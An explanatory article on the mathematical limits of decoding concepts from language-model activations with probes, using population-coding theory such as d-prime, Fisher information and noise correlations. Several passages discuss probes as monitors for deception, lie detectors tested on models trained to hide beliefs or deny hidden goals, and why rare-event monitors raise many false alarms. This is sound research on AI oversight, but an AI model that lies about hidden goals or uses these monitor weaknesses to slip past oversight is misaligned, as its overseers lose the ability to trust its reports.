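# Theoretical limits on decoding concepts from model activations

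## Population codes, probes and what counts as noise in a network

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). At every token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from these vectors alone, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true. The property is called the concept variable, and it has a value for each input. How accurate the probe's predictions can be is partly a mathematical question. Neuroscientists have studied a similar question for decades in the theory of population coding, namely how well it is possible to recover a stimulus or a movement from the activity of many noisy neurons.

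The researchers who developed probing wanted to know what language models had learned about grammar. Between 2016 and 2019, they extracted many properties from activations, such as syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probing, once a technique for diagnosing frozen models, also came to be used for monitoring them, with probes that look for high-stakes conversations or deceptive intent.

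The limits matter because developers now act on probe scores. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes on the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT to flag factual claims that were probably false, and then to grade the model's attempts to retract or correct them. The grades served as the reward in further training. With the probes still running beside the trained model, the procedure cut hallucinated claims by 58%. A probe grade cost about a ninetieth as much as a grade from the larger model with web search that had supplied the labels. These probes pool several tokens by attention, so they are more flexible than linear probes. Training on probe grades pushes a model toward whatever the probe scores highly, including claims that the probe gets wrong.

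### How a population represents a variable

Most neurons respond to a broad range of stimuli. A neuron in a motion-sensitive part of the brain, for example, fires most for one direction of movement and somewhat less for nearby directions. Its tuning curve plots its average response against the stimulus. Suppose three neurons have preferred directions of 0°, 120° and 240°, and each fires on average 10 + 8 cos(θ − preferred direction) spikes when something moves in direction θ. Movement at 60° then produces, on average, 14, 14 and 2 spikes. The first neuron averages 14 spikes at both 60° and 300°, so its average alone doesn't determine the direction. The second neuron distinguishes these two directions because it averages 14 spikes at 60° and only 2 at 300°. This representation of a variable by the joint activity of many units is called a population code.

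A weighted sum is enough to read the pattern. Multiplying the three counts by the cosines of the preferred directions (1, −½ and −½) and adding the results always gives 12 cos θ. Here the sum is 14 − 7 − 1 = 6, so cos θ is ½. Using the sines as weights gives 12 sin θ, and the two sums together determine the angle. *Neural population coding* (Panzeri, Macke and colleagues, 2015) explains that where diverse tuning curves partly overlap, the neurons carry complementary information and the population discriminates better between similar stimuli.

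We have so far treated each neuron's response to a stimulus as fixed at its average, but real neurons' spike counts vary when the same movement is shown again. Different neurons' deviations from their averages also tend to be correlated. Neuroscientists call the correlation between two neurons' deviations at a fixed stimulus their noise correlation. They distinguish it from signal correlation, which is the similarity of the two neurons' average responses across stimuli.

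The pattern of shared deviations can matter more than their size. If all three neurons fire two spikes too many, the cosine and sine sums don't change, because each set of weights adds up to zero. If the first neuron fires one spike too many and the second one too few, the counts become 15, 13 and 2, and the sums now give a direction of about 52°. This disturbance is smaller, but it shifts the decoded direction because it resembles the effect of a real change in direction.

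For any number of units and a concept with two values, such as true and false, the signal direction, Δμ, is the mean activation vector for true cases minus the mean for false ones. The noise covariance, Σ, is a matrix with one row and one column per unit. At a fixed concept value, its diagonal entries are the units' variances, and its other entries measure how much each pair of units varies together. Dividing the entry for units i and j by the product of their standard deviations gives their noise correlation. The performance of the best linear readout depends on both Δμ and Σ, through d′² = Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ.

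### Reading a layer with and without labels

A linear probe applies the same kind of weighted sum to a network. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common form as a logistic regression on the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output) at one layer and one token. To build a probe for truth, a researcher collects statements with known labels, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", runs each through the model, and stores the activation vector x at, say, the last token. The regression then finds a vector of weights w, one for each entry of x, and a constant b, so that 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)) is close to 1 for true statements and to 0 for false ones. The model's own weights do not change. The probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary and classifies everything on one side as true.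 It is best judged by its accuracy on statements that were not used to fit it.

More flexible probes can learn a curved decision boundary or use activations from more of the network. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained a small transformer that attends across tokens and layers. This design assumes very little about how the network represents concepts.

A probe needs labels, so it can find only concepts that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, small network trained to reproduce an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes a strength for every dictionary entry, usually a weighted sum of the activations with negative results set to zero. Its decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many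 entries at once. A person or another model then examines the inputs on which an entry is strong and names it, for example "medical advice". Barez and colleagues note that the method descends from decades of work on sparse coding. By mid-2024 researchers were using it to extract features from models with billions of parameters. Each entry is still a readout of the layer, similar in form to a linear probe, so noise and interference affect it too.

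### Presence, readability and use

There are three separate questions about a layer and a concept: whether the layer holds information about the concept, whether a given decoder can read that information there, and whether the network uses it. A good probe score is mainly evidence about the second, though people often take it as an answer to all three.

The mutual information I(C; X) measures how much information about a concept C is present in the activations X. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about C that comes from learning X, for an observer with unlimited computing power. By the data-processing inequality, if a network computes X from an input S, then I(C; X) ≤ I(C; S), so processing the input cannot add information about the concept. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that if every sentence has its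 own distinct activations, an ideal observer can recover the sentence from them. It follows, without any need for a probe, that the activations of the language model BERT hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that activations are unique. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a broad class of transformer language models. The proof treats the squared distance between the activation vectors of two different prompts as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume. The paper rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random initial weights therefore give them different activations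 with probability one, and this remains true during training because gradient descent cannot map a region with volume into a set without any. There were no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models.

They also recovered exact prompts, token by token, by trying candidates until one reproduced the observed activations. That procedure needs the vectors at every position of a layer. In principle, the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but no one has yet designed an efficient way to recover the prompt from it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the general point that recovery has a single correct answer that is hard to compute.

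Some concepts depend on the model as well as the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, where the denial is a lie for one and honest for the other. The transcripts had the same structure, yet their most flexible probe ranked lies above honest denials 99.5% of the time. The inequality still holds as long as the "input" includes the weights, which is where the two models differ.

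How easily a concept can be read from activations depends on the decoder. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intercepted ciphertext, which holds everything the plain text does for an observer with unlimited computing power but is nearly worthless to anyone else. The paper's measure fixes a family 𝒱 of permitted decoders. It takes the smallest average error (in log loss) that any member of 𝒱 achieves without seeing the activations, and subtracts the smallest average error that any member achieves after seeing them. This difference equals ordinary mutual information if 𝒱 includes every decoder. If 𝒱 includes only linear decoders, it is the largest reduction in average log loss that a linear probe could get from the activations. Processing can increase this quantity, as decrypting a message does. A layer can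 therefore make a concept easier to read linearly than it was in the previous layer, even though the total information stays the same or shrinks.

Limited data restrict a decoder in a similar way. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves that the data-processing inequality fails for a learner who has seen only finitely many examples. Pimentel and colleagues had already seen this in practice. BERT's activations must hold at least as much information about a word's part of speech as a fixed vector for the word, since the word can be recovered from them. But when they trained the best probes they could on eleven languages, the probes extracted more information from BERT than from the fixed vectors in only five. In Turkish the estimated remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with the fixed vectors, although the true uncertainty with BERT cannot be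 higher.

A failed probe is thus poor evidence that the information is missing. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models that they had trained to hold a hidden belief. Detectors that read activations performed much worse on these models, although on models merely prompted to lie they had improved as the models became more capable. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues later used Cooney and colleagues' hidden-goal setting but changed the decoder and its training. They trained richer probes on 163,016 transcripts and found them highly effective.

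A probe's success is also ambiguous. In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a classifier that predicts a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy may do so by identifying the word and mapping it to its category. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) points out that a probe can recover parts of many variables even from a layer with random weights, because random mixtures of the input still depend on the input.

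Decoding a quantity from a network's activations does not establish that the network uses it. Prasad and colleagues state the usual criterion for use, which is that altering the decoded quantity inside the network must systematically change behaviour. A quantity can be decodable and still fail this test. For example, in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) removed the directions that his truth probes read and found the models' answers largely unchanged.

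### What varies when the network does not

Population coding theory assumes that a neuron's response varies when the same stimulus is repeated. A trained network produces the same activations each time it receives the same input, so it has no noise in this sense, and the theory might seem not to apply to probes.

Neuroscientists define noise more broadly than that. In *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021) use "noise" for whatever makes responses to an identical stimulus differ from trial to trial. They explicitly include the deterministic case, in which other stimuli or internal processing cause activity that interferes with the code for the stimulus. Panzeri and colleagues attribute a significant part of trial-to-trial variability to changes in brain state, such as shifts in chemical signalling. Much of the noise in a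 recording therefore carries information about something the experimenter did not record.

For a probe, the equivalent of repeating a stimulus is holding the concept value fixed while changing everything else. True statements differ in topic, length, wording and grammar, and each difference changes the activations. This variation is the noise that Σ describes. Some of it reaches the readout as interference, where other active features contribute to the weighted sum because their directions overlap with the concept's. Overlap is unavoidable under superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Literal randomness contributes little. Dropout, which switches off units at random, normally runs only during training. Low numerical precision rounds activations and can merge neighbouring vectors; Nikolaou and colleagues list quantization, which stores numbers coarsely,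 as one way to create collisions that their theorem otherwise rules out. Random choice of the next word changes the text the network processes afterwards, but does not change the activations for any given text.

This substitution changes what a limit on decoding can mean. In brain recordings, random noise limits how well any decoder can perform. In a network, an unrestricted decoder could recover the text from the activations and infer the concept from it, with errors only where the text itself is ambiguous. On a fixed list of inputs, even a lookup table would be perfect. Limits like those in population coding appear only when the decoder is restricted, for instance to weighted sums, and must handle inputs it has not seen.

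A layer's noise covariance, and the probe that looks best, depend on which inputs are used to measure them. Suppose a layer has two units. Unit A holds c + t and unit B holds t, where c is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and t is 0 for statements about geography and 3 for statements about history. On geography alone, A equals c and B is always 0. Neither unit varies at a fixed value of c, so there is no noise, and a probe that uses only the sign of A makes no mistakes. On a false statement about history, however, A equals 2, and the same probe classifies the statement as true. When the data include both topics, A and B vary together perfectly at each fixed value of c, and a probe can learn to subtract B from A and recover c exactly.

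The definition of the concept also affects how much correlated noise an experimenter measures, as Bae, Kim and Kim (2021) showed with image classifiers in *Lessons From Deep Neural Networks for Studying the Coding Principles*. They trained a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and treated each of its ten output units as a group of neurons tuned to one class. Because the trained network is deterministic, they added a random model that generated nine neurons for each unit. They then imagined an experimenter who shows 1,000 pictures of dogs and treats them all as repeats of one stimulus, "dog". The average correlation among neurons in the dog group is 0.099 if the neurons code for the class, and 0.275 if they code for individual breeds. The excess is signal correlation, which arises because neurons with similar preferences among breeds rise and fall together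 as the breed changes, but the experimenter counts it as noise. In a much more accurate network, a fine-tuned ResNet18, the two values were 0.199 and 0.360. A hidden internal rhythm that raised the activity of all the neurons on half of the trials and lowered it on the other half had a similar effect, increasing the correlation in the first network's dog group from 0.097 to 0.371.

The exact figures depend on Bae and colleagues' random model, but the direction of the effect is general. The covariance of two units within a broad class equals their average covariance within its subclasses plus the covariance of their subclass means. When both units favour the same subclasses, the second term is positive and using the broad label inflates the estimate.

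For the neurons in this simulation, there is a correct answer to what counts as noise, because some randomness remains once the breed is fixed. In an ordinary network, a layer's noise covariance depends on the concept and the set of inputs. If "true statement" is narrowed to true statements about history, and then to those of a certain length and wording, the covariance changes at each step and reaches zero when only one input is left. But a researcher can record every unit and choose every input, and so can hold the topic fixed, vary the wording, and measure how much topic and wording each contribute to Σ. An experimenter can rarely do this with a living brain.

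## The best accuracy a linear probe can reach

The choice of concept and inputs determines the signal direction Δμ and the noise covariance Σ. These limit how far apart a weighted sum of activations can place the two concept values, relative to the noise. The largest possible squared separation is d′² = Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ.

### Deriving the best readout

A probe with weights w turns each activation vector x into a single score, wᵀx. The average score for true cases exceeds the average for false cases by wᵀΔμ. Among cases with the same concept value, the score has variance wᵀΣw, assuming for now that Σ is the same for true and false cases. The best probe has the largest gap relative to this spread, so it maximises (wᵀΔμ)² / (wᵀΣw). Rescaling the weights doesn't change this ratio, because the gap and the standard deviation grow by the same factor.

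If the units varied independently and by the same amount, the best weights would be Δμ. A change of coordinates reduces every other case to this one. Multiplying the activations by Σ^(−1/2) gives the noise variance 1 in every direction and turns the signal direction into Σ^(−1/2)Δμ. In the new coordinates the best readout points along the signal, and in the original coordinates the same readout has weights w = Σ⁻¹Δμ. Statisticians call this method linear discriminant analysis. The distance between the two average scores, measured in standard deviations of the score, is d′, and its square is the signal's squared length in the new coordinates, Δμᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δμ.

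If the two concept values are equally common and the noise is Gaussian, the best threshold lies halfway between the two average scores, d′/2 standard deviations from each. The probe errs when noise pushes a score across the threshold, so its accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The accuracy is 69% at d′ = 1, 84% at d′ = 2, 93% at d′ = 3 and 98% at d′ = 4.

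Under these assumptions, a more flexible probe would gain nothing. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) derives the probability of each class given x for two equally common Gaussian classes with the same covariance. This probability has exactly the form that logistic regression fits, with w = Σ⁻¹Δμ. With enough data, the usual linear probe therefore finds the best readout without inverting Σ.

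### What fails without the assumptions

Unequal frequencies leave the best weights unchanged and only shift the constant b, by the logarithm of the odds. Unequal covariances matter more, because they make the best boundary curved. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal give an example with two round clouds of points, one wider than the other, where the best boundary is a circle around the narrower cloud.

The formula can also give chance accuracy when a linear probe can do better. Suppose a unit is always 0 for false statements and is +3 or −3, equally often, for true ones. The two means are equal, so d′ = 0 and Φ(d′/2) gives 50%. But a linear probe with its threshold at 1.5 reaches 75%, because it correctly classifies all the false statements and half of the true ones. A probe that squares the activation reaches 100%.

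If the noise is not Gaussian, d′ still measures the best ratio of gap to spread but no longer determines the accuracy. For example, when d′ = 3, a threshold halfway between the two class means is 1.5 standard deviations from each, so a probe is never wrong if the noise always shifts the score by exactly one standard deviation in either direction. If the shape of the noise is unknown, Cantelli's inequality, a standard bound on the tails of a distribution, guarantees an accuracy of only 69%.

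Occasional extreme values especially degrade a linear readout because they inflate the variance. In *Detection of weak signals under arbitrary noise distributions* (Zschetzsche, Weimar and colleagues, 2026), a small neural network transformed magnetic sensor data with spiky noise before a standard detection step. The network learned to compress the outliers, and detection improved by a large margin over conventional methods. The raw data already contained the information behind this improvement, but a linear readout could not use it.

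### Continuous variables and Fisher information

Some concepts have a continuous range of values, such as the year of an event or the direction of a movement. *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks* (Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues, 2025) uses Fisher information, the standard statistical measure of how precisely a decoder can estimate such a value, θ. Fisher information is the average of (∂ log p(x; θ)/∂θ)², where p(x; θ) is the probability density of the activity x when the variable equals θ. It is large when a small change in θ makes the observed activity much more or much less likely. The variance of any unbiased estimate of θ is at least 1 divided by the Fisher information (the Cramér–Rao bound).

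Computing this quantity requires the full distribution of the activity, which is out of reach for hundreds of units. Linear Fisher information needs only the means and the covariance:

J(θ) = μ′(θ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ′(θ),

where μ′(θ) is the rate at which the mean activity changes with θ. It is the continuous version of d′². Two values of θ a small distance δ apart have means that differ by about δμ′, so their d′² is about Jδ². In *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* (Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, 2015), linear Fisher information is the inverse of the variance of the best linear estimate near a given θ. It never exceeds the full Fisher information, and it equals it when the noise is Gaussian with a covariance that does not depend on θ.

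For the three direction-tuned neurons in the previous section, the squared slopes of the tuning curves add up to 96 at every θ, with angles in radians. If each neuron has independent noise with variance 10, then J = 9.6, and no unbiased linear estimate can have a standard deviation below about 0.32 radians, or 18.5°.

The two kinds of information can differ greatly. Weimar and colleagues simulated 50 independent Gaussian values with mean zero and treated their standard deviation as the quantity to estimate. The means don't change with the standard deviation, so J = 0, while the full Fisher information is 100. They then mixed the values at random, applied a nonlinear function to each mixture, and calculated J for the result. As they added more mixtures, J rose towards the full Fisher information. The nonlinear function added no information, but it made the existing information available to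 a weighted sum. Kanitscheider and colleagues note that neurons in the primary visual cortex have substantial linear information about the orientation of an edge but little about faces, so later areas must extract information about faces by nonlinear processing.

Two conditions limit what the bound implies for a probe. The best linear weights generally differ from one value of θ to another, but a probe for dates, for example, uses the same weights for every century. Weimar and colleagues note that this is why ordinary linear regression generally does worse than 1/J. The simple form of the bound also covers only unbiased estimates. Probes trained with a penalty on large weights tend to make predictions closer to the average, which lowers the variance but adds a systematic error.

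### Noise matters only where it meets the signal

A covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the noise is uncorrelated. Let λᵢ be the variance of the noise along direction i, and θᵢ the angle between this direction and Δμ. (These angles have nothing to do with the variable θ above.) Then

d′² = |Δμ|² Σᵢ cos²θᵢ / λᵢ,

where Σᵢ means a sum over all the directions. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, use this form for linear Fisher information. The cos²θᵢ add up to 1, so each is the share of the signal's squared length that lies along one noise direction. Noise in a direction with no share of the signal has no effect, however strong it is. For this reason, J stays at 9.6 if the three direction-tuned neurons also rise and fall together, a disturbance that left the decoded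 direction unchanged in the previous section.

Because each share is divided by λᵢ, a low-variance direction can contribute far more to d′² than a high-variance direction with a larger share. Suppose |Δμ|² = 100, with 90% of it along a direction with noise variance 100 and 10% along a direction with noise variance 1. The high-variance direction contributes 0.9 to d′² and the low-variance one contributes 10. A probe that uses both reaches 95% accuracy, while one that uses only the high-variance direction reaches 68%. Researchers who reduce activations to their highest-variance directions before fitting a probe can therefore lose most of the signal the probe could have used.

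Moosavi and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in recordings from the visual cortex of five mice, with between 17,631 and 21,469 neurons per animal. The strongest noise directions had the largest shares of the signal. The weak noise directions were nearly perpendicular to the signal, but they could still contribute substantially to the information because their variances were so small.

If λᵢ is zero for some direction that carries part of the signal, the sum is infinite and a linear probe can be perfect. This was the case for the two-unit layer in the previous section, where subtracting one unit from the other removed the topic.

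### When correlation helps and when it harms

Two units are enough to see how correlation affects a probe. Let both have variance 1 and noise correlation ρ. If the concept shifts their means by a and b, the formula becomes

d′² = (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose that Δμ = (1, 1), so both units are more active for true statements. Without correlation, d′² is 2. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 1.33, and the best accuracy drops from 76% to 72%. The shared noise moves both units up or down together, just as the concept does, so averaging them removes less of it. For Δμ = (1, −1), the same correlation raises d′² from 2 to 4 and the accuracy to 84%, because the probe now subtracts one unit from the other, which cancels noise they share. *Speed modulations in grid cell information geometry* gives the general formula for this second case, d′² = 2/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation.

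These cases illustrate the sign rule, which Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown proved for populations of any size in *The sign rule and beyond* (2013). The signal correlation of two units is positive here if the concept shifts them in the same direction and negative if it shifts them in opposite directions. If every pair's noise correlation has the opposite sign to its signal correlation, linear Fisher information is higher than it would be if the units' noise were independent. If the signs agree for every pair, the information is lower, but Hu and colleagues proved this half of the rule only for very weak correlations.

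The restriction is necessary because strong correlations can reverse the effect. For Δμ = (1, 0.5), d′² is 1.25 without correlation. It falls to 1 at ρ = 0.5 but rises to 1.84 at ρ = 0.9, even though both units shift in the same direction. *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (2024) derives the critical correlation for a pair of neurons with equal variances. For Δμ = (a, b), it is 2ab/(a² + b²), or 0.8 in this example. Above this value, the units share so much noise that subtracting one from the other removes more noise than signal. With equal shifts, the critical value is 1, so positive correlation never helps.

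Hu and colleagues also simulated 20 neurons with varied tuning curves and searched for the correlations that would make a linear estimate most accurate. When they allowed only weak correlations, the best pattern followed the sign rule. As they allowed stronger ones, the best patterns increasingly violated it, and many different patterns completely removed the effect of noise. Therefore, neither the average correlation in a layer nor even the sign of every correlation reliably predicts how accurate a linear probe can be.

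### Large weights do not show where a concept is

For the pair with Δμ = (1, 0.5) and ρ = 0.5, the best weights are proportional to (1, 0). The second unit responds to the concept, but the probe gives it no weight because, at this noise correlation, it adds no information to what the first unit provides.

Conversely, a unit that carries no signal can get a large weight solely because it helps cancel noise. Suppose Δμ = (1, 0) and ρ = 0.8, so that only the first unit carries signal. The best weights are (2.78, −2.22). When the second unit is above its average, the first probably is too, for reasons unrelated to the concept. Subtracting 0.8 times the second unit from the first removes this predictable part and cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.36. This raises d′² from 1 to 2.78 and the best accuracy from 69% to 80%.

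Brain imaging researchers ran into this problem when they read maps of classifier weights as maps of brain function. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give an example where a channel with no signal gets twice the weight of the channel that has it. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place. A weight vector has to both amplify the signal and suppress the noise, and we can't tell from a single weight which of the two it is for.

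Their correction multiplies the weights by the covariance of the data. The result, which they call an activation pattern, is proportional to the covariance of each unit with the probe's score. For the best readout, Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹Δμ = Δμ. In the last example, Σw is (1, 0), which correctly locates the signal in the first unit. Haufe and colleagues use the covariance of all the data, including the variation due to the concept itself, but for the best readout this changes only the length of the pattern.

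The same distinction applies to directions in a language model's activation space. The weight vector in the example lies 39° from the signal direction, so a researcher who takes a probe's weights as "the truth direction" may be looking at a mixture of truth and whatever the probe has to cancel. The correction describes only the score that the probe computes, so if the probe partly tracks the topic, its pattern will include units that respond to the topic.

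### From accuracy to reliable alarms

The 93% accuracy applies when the two concept values are equally common, but a monitor for deception or dangerous requests has to detect something rare. If d′ = 3, the noise is Gaussian, and the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs, the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average harmless score and 0.67 below the average harmful one. The probe then catches about 75% of harmful inputs.

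If 1 input in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 inputs include 100 harmful ones, and the probe catches 75 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless inputs, so only about 7% of the inputs it flags are harmful.

If the threshold were raised until half of the alarms were right, the probe would catch only about 35% of harmful inputs. Keeping the catch rate at 75% with half of the alarms right would require raising d′ from 3 to about 3.85, and so d′² from 9 to almost 15. On balanced data, this improvement would raise accuracy only from 93% to 97%.

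Hollinsworth and colleagues' most flexible lie probe ranked a lie above an honest denial 99.5% of the time. If its scores were Gaussian with equal spread for both groups, the same calculation would give a d′ of about 3.6. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe would detect about 91% of lies, but if 1 statement in 1,000 were a lie, only about 8% of the statements it flagged would be lies.

These figures depend on the far tails of the score distribution, where the Gaussian assumption is least reliable. Two probes with the same d′ can have very different false alarm rates at a high threshold if one occasionally gives harmless inputs an extreme score. An operator therefore has to measure the false alarm rate on a large set of harmless inputs.

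### Fisher information in trained networks

Weimar and colleagues followed Fisher information layer by layer through networks that estimate a continuous quantity. In their main experiment, the network estimated the horizontal position of a small figure on a slide from camera images taken in light so weak that camera noise dominated. Before training, the network had random weights and lost a significant part of the information at each non-invertible step. After training, about 80% of the information in the image reached the single output unit, and on simulated Gaussian data almost all of it did.

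They traced the missing 20% to the range of positions the network had to cover. When they trained networks on fewer positions, more of the information reached the output, and with only three neighbouring positions the loss disappeared. A network can therefore come close to the Cramér–Rao bound, most easily over a narrow range. The result covers feedforward networks without skip connections, whereas transformers have them.

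Training can also concentrate information where it is most useful for the task. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then generated 31 images that change gradually from a 4 into a 9. They added independent noise to the last hidden layer and computed the layer's Fisher information about an image's position in the sequence. After training, the information was highest near the boundary between the two digits. A decoder could therefore tell two ambiguous images apart more easily than two clear 4s the same distance apart in the sequence.

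Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, used d′² to compare whole networks. They calculated how much a small change in an image moves a layer's activations, converted this into a d′² under an assumed noise covariance, and averaged over images. They tested the measure on pairs of small, independently trained image networks by matching each layer of one to its counterpart in the other. The matches were correct up to 93.8% of the time, about as often as with a standard comparison of activations (94.4%). In this test they assumed that the noise was equally strong in every direction, which makes d′² the squared length of the change divided by the noise variance. The test therefore can't show any of the effects of correlation described above.

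In all three studies, the noise came from a camera, a simulation or an assumption the researchers made. For a truth probe in a language model, researchers have to estimate the noise covariance, Σ, from labelled activations. For a layer with 4,096 units, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries.

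## Redundancy and shared noise when neurons are added

Adding units can never lower a probe's best d′², because the probe can always give the extra units a weight of zero. If every unit added independent information, a layer with thousands of units would allow almost perfect decoding of any concept that shifts their activity even slightly. But if the units share noise that shifts their activity in the same pattern as the concept does, d′² approaches a ceiling, and the probe may stop improving long before it includes every unit in the layer.

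### A ceiling from weak correlations

Suppose each unit has noise variance 1 and a mean that is 0.5 higher for true statements than for false ones. If the noise is independent across units, each unit adds 0.25 to d′². A hundred units then give a d′² of 25 and, with Gaussian noise, an accuracy of 99.4%.

Now suppose that the noise of every pair of units has a correlation of 0.1. The units are interchangeable, so the best probe weights them equally and in effect adds them up. The sum is 0.5N higher for true statements, and its variance is N + 0.1N(N − 1), where N comes from the units individually and the rest from their shared noise. Dividing the squared difference by the variance gives

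d′² = 0.25N / (1 + 0.1(N − 1)).

For large N, the numerator and denominator of this fraction both grow in proportion to N, so d′² approaches 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 and never exceeds it. Accuracy levels off near 78.5%, the same as with ten independent units.

Neuroscientists once estimated correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 in a motion area of the monkey brain, and some used this kind of calculation to suggest that accuracy would not improve beyond about 100 neurons. Abbott and Dayan (1999), in *The Effect of Correlated Variability on the Accuracy of a Population Code*, showed that this limit depends on all the neurons responding to the stimulus in the same way. Suppose that half of the units in the example are 0.5 lower for true statements instead of 0.5 higher, while every pair still has a noise correlation of +0.1. The best probe now adds the units that rise and subtracts the units that fall, which cancels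 the noise they share. Then d′² = 0.25N/0.9, which grows without limit as N increases and is slightly higher than for independent units.

| Units | Independent noise | Correlation 0.1, all shifts in the same direction | Correlation 0.1, half of the shifts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78.5% | 71.7% | 79.8% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 77.6% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 78.4% | over 99.9% |

The units don't need to split into equal halves for this to work. If their shifts have mean m and variance v across units, and every pair has noise correlation ρ, Abbott and Dayan's formula amounts to

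d′² = Nm² / (1 + ρ(N − 1)) + Nv / (1 − ρ).

The part with m levels off as N grows, but the part with v grows in proportion to N. If the shifts average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a thousand units allow an accuracy of 96.7%, compared with 78.4% if every shift is 0.5. Panzeri, Janotte and colleagues (2022), in *Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits*, explain that the more the neurons differ, the less likely it is that the noise has the same shape as the signal. A probe has to use the differences between units to benefit. A plain average of the units cannot exceed 78.5%, however many it includes.

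### What a redundant unit adds

Moosavi and colleagues derive how much the best d′² rises when a probe reads one more unit. Their formula has a simple interpretation. First, predict the new unit's noise from the noise of the existing units by linear regression. Then apply the same regression weights to the existing units' shifts between false and true. This gives the shift that the new unit would have if it merely repeated the others. The increase in d′² is

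(actual shift − predicted shift)² / (noise variance that the regression leaves unexplained).

In the example where all the units shift by 0.5, the regression predicts a shift of 0.26 for the eleventh unit, which adds 0.06 to d′². For the 101st unit, it predicts 0.46, and the gain is 0.002. An independent unit would add 0.25 in either position. The same formula explains why a unit with no shift could raise d′² in the previous section. Its noise was correlated with the other unit's, so the regression predicts a nonzero shift, which differs from the unit's actual shift of zero.

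Researchers often measure redundancy by independently shuffling each unit's recorded values among inputs with the same concept value. This keeps every unit's means and variance but removes the noise correlations. The remaining information, called shuffled information, is the sum of what the units would contribute if their noise were independent. Redundancy is the shuffled information minus the real information. For a hundred units with equal shifts, the shuffled information is 25 and the real information is 2.3, so the redundancy is 22.7. When half of the shifts are reversed, the redundancy is −2.8 because the correlations increase the information.

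According to Panzeri and colleagues, shuffling increases the information in most recordings from living brains, usually because neurons with similar tuning also have positively correlated noise. However, high redundancy does not imply a ceiling on information. A hundred units with shifts of 0.5 ± 0.1 have shuffled information of 26 and real information of only 3.4, but the real information grows without limit as more such units are added.

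### Noise that imitates the signal

Information has a ceiling as neurons are added if some of the noise moves the activity along the signal direction, Δμ. *Information-limiting correlations* (Moreno-Bote et al., 2014) calls the resulting pattern differential correlations. Suppose a population has noise covariance Σ₀ and linear information I₀ = Δμᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ Δμ. If an extra disturbance shifts the activity on each input by a random multiple of Δμ, and this multiple has variance ε, the covariance becomes Σ₀ + εΔμΔμᵀ.

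To see the effect on a probe, scale its weights so that the average score is 1 higher for true cases than for false ones. The disturbance then adds exactly ε to the variance of the score, whatever the weights are, because a readout that responds to the signal responds in the same way to noise that imitates it. Without the disturbance, the smallest possible variance is 1/I₀. With it, the smallest variance is 1/I₀ + ε, and the information is the inverse of this:

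I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀).

However large I₀ becomes, I stays below 1/ε. In the example with equal shifts, ε = 0.4, so the ceiling is 1/0.4 = 2.5. If half of the shifts are reversed but the correlations all remain positive, the ceiling disappears because the shared noise no longer points along Δμ.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues proposed that only differential correlations can limit information, but their proof covered only particular kinds of covariance matrix. Moosavi and colleagues proved the claim for growing subsets of a fixed population. If the information in the subsets rises towards a finite limit I∞, subtracting ΔμΔμᵀ/I∞ from the noise covariance always leaves a valid covariance matrix. The noise therefore contains differential correlations of strength ε = 1/I∞.

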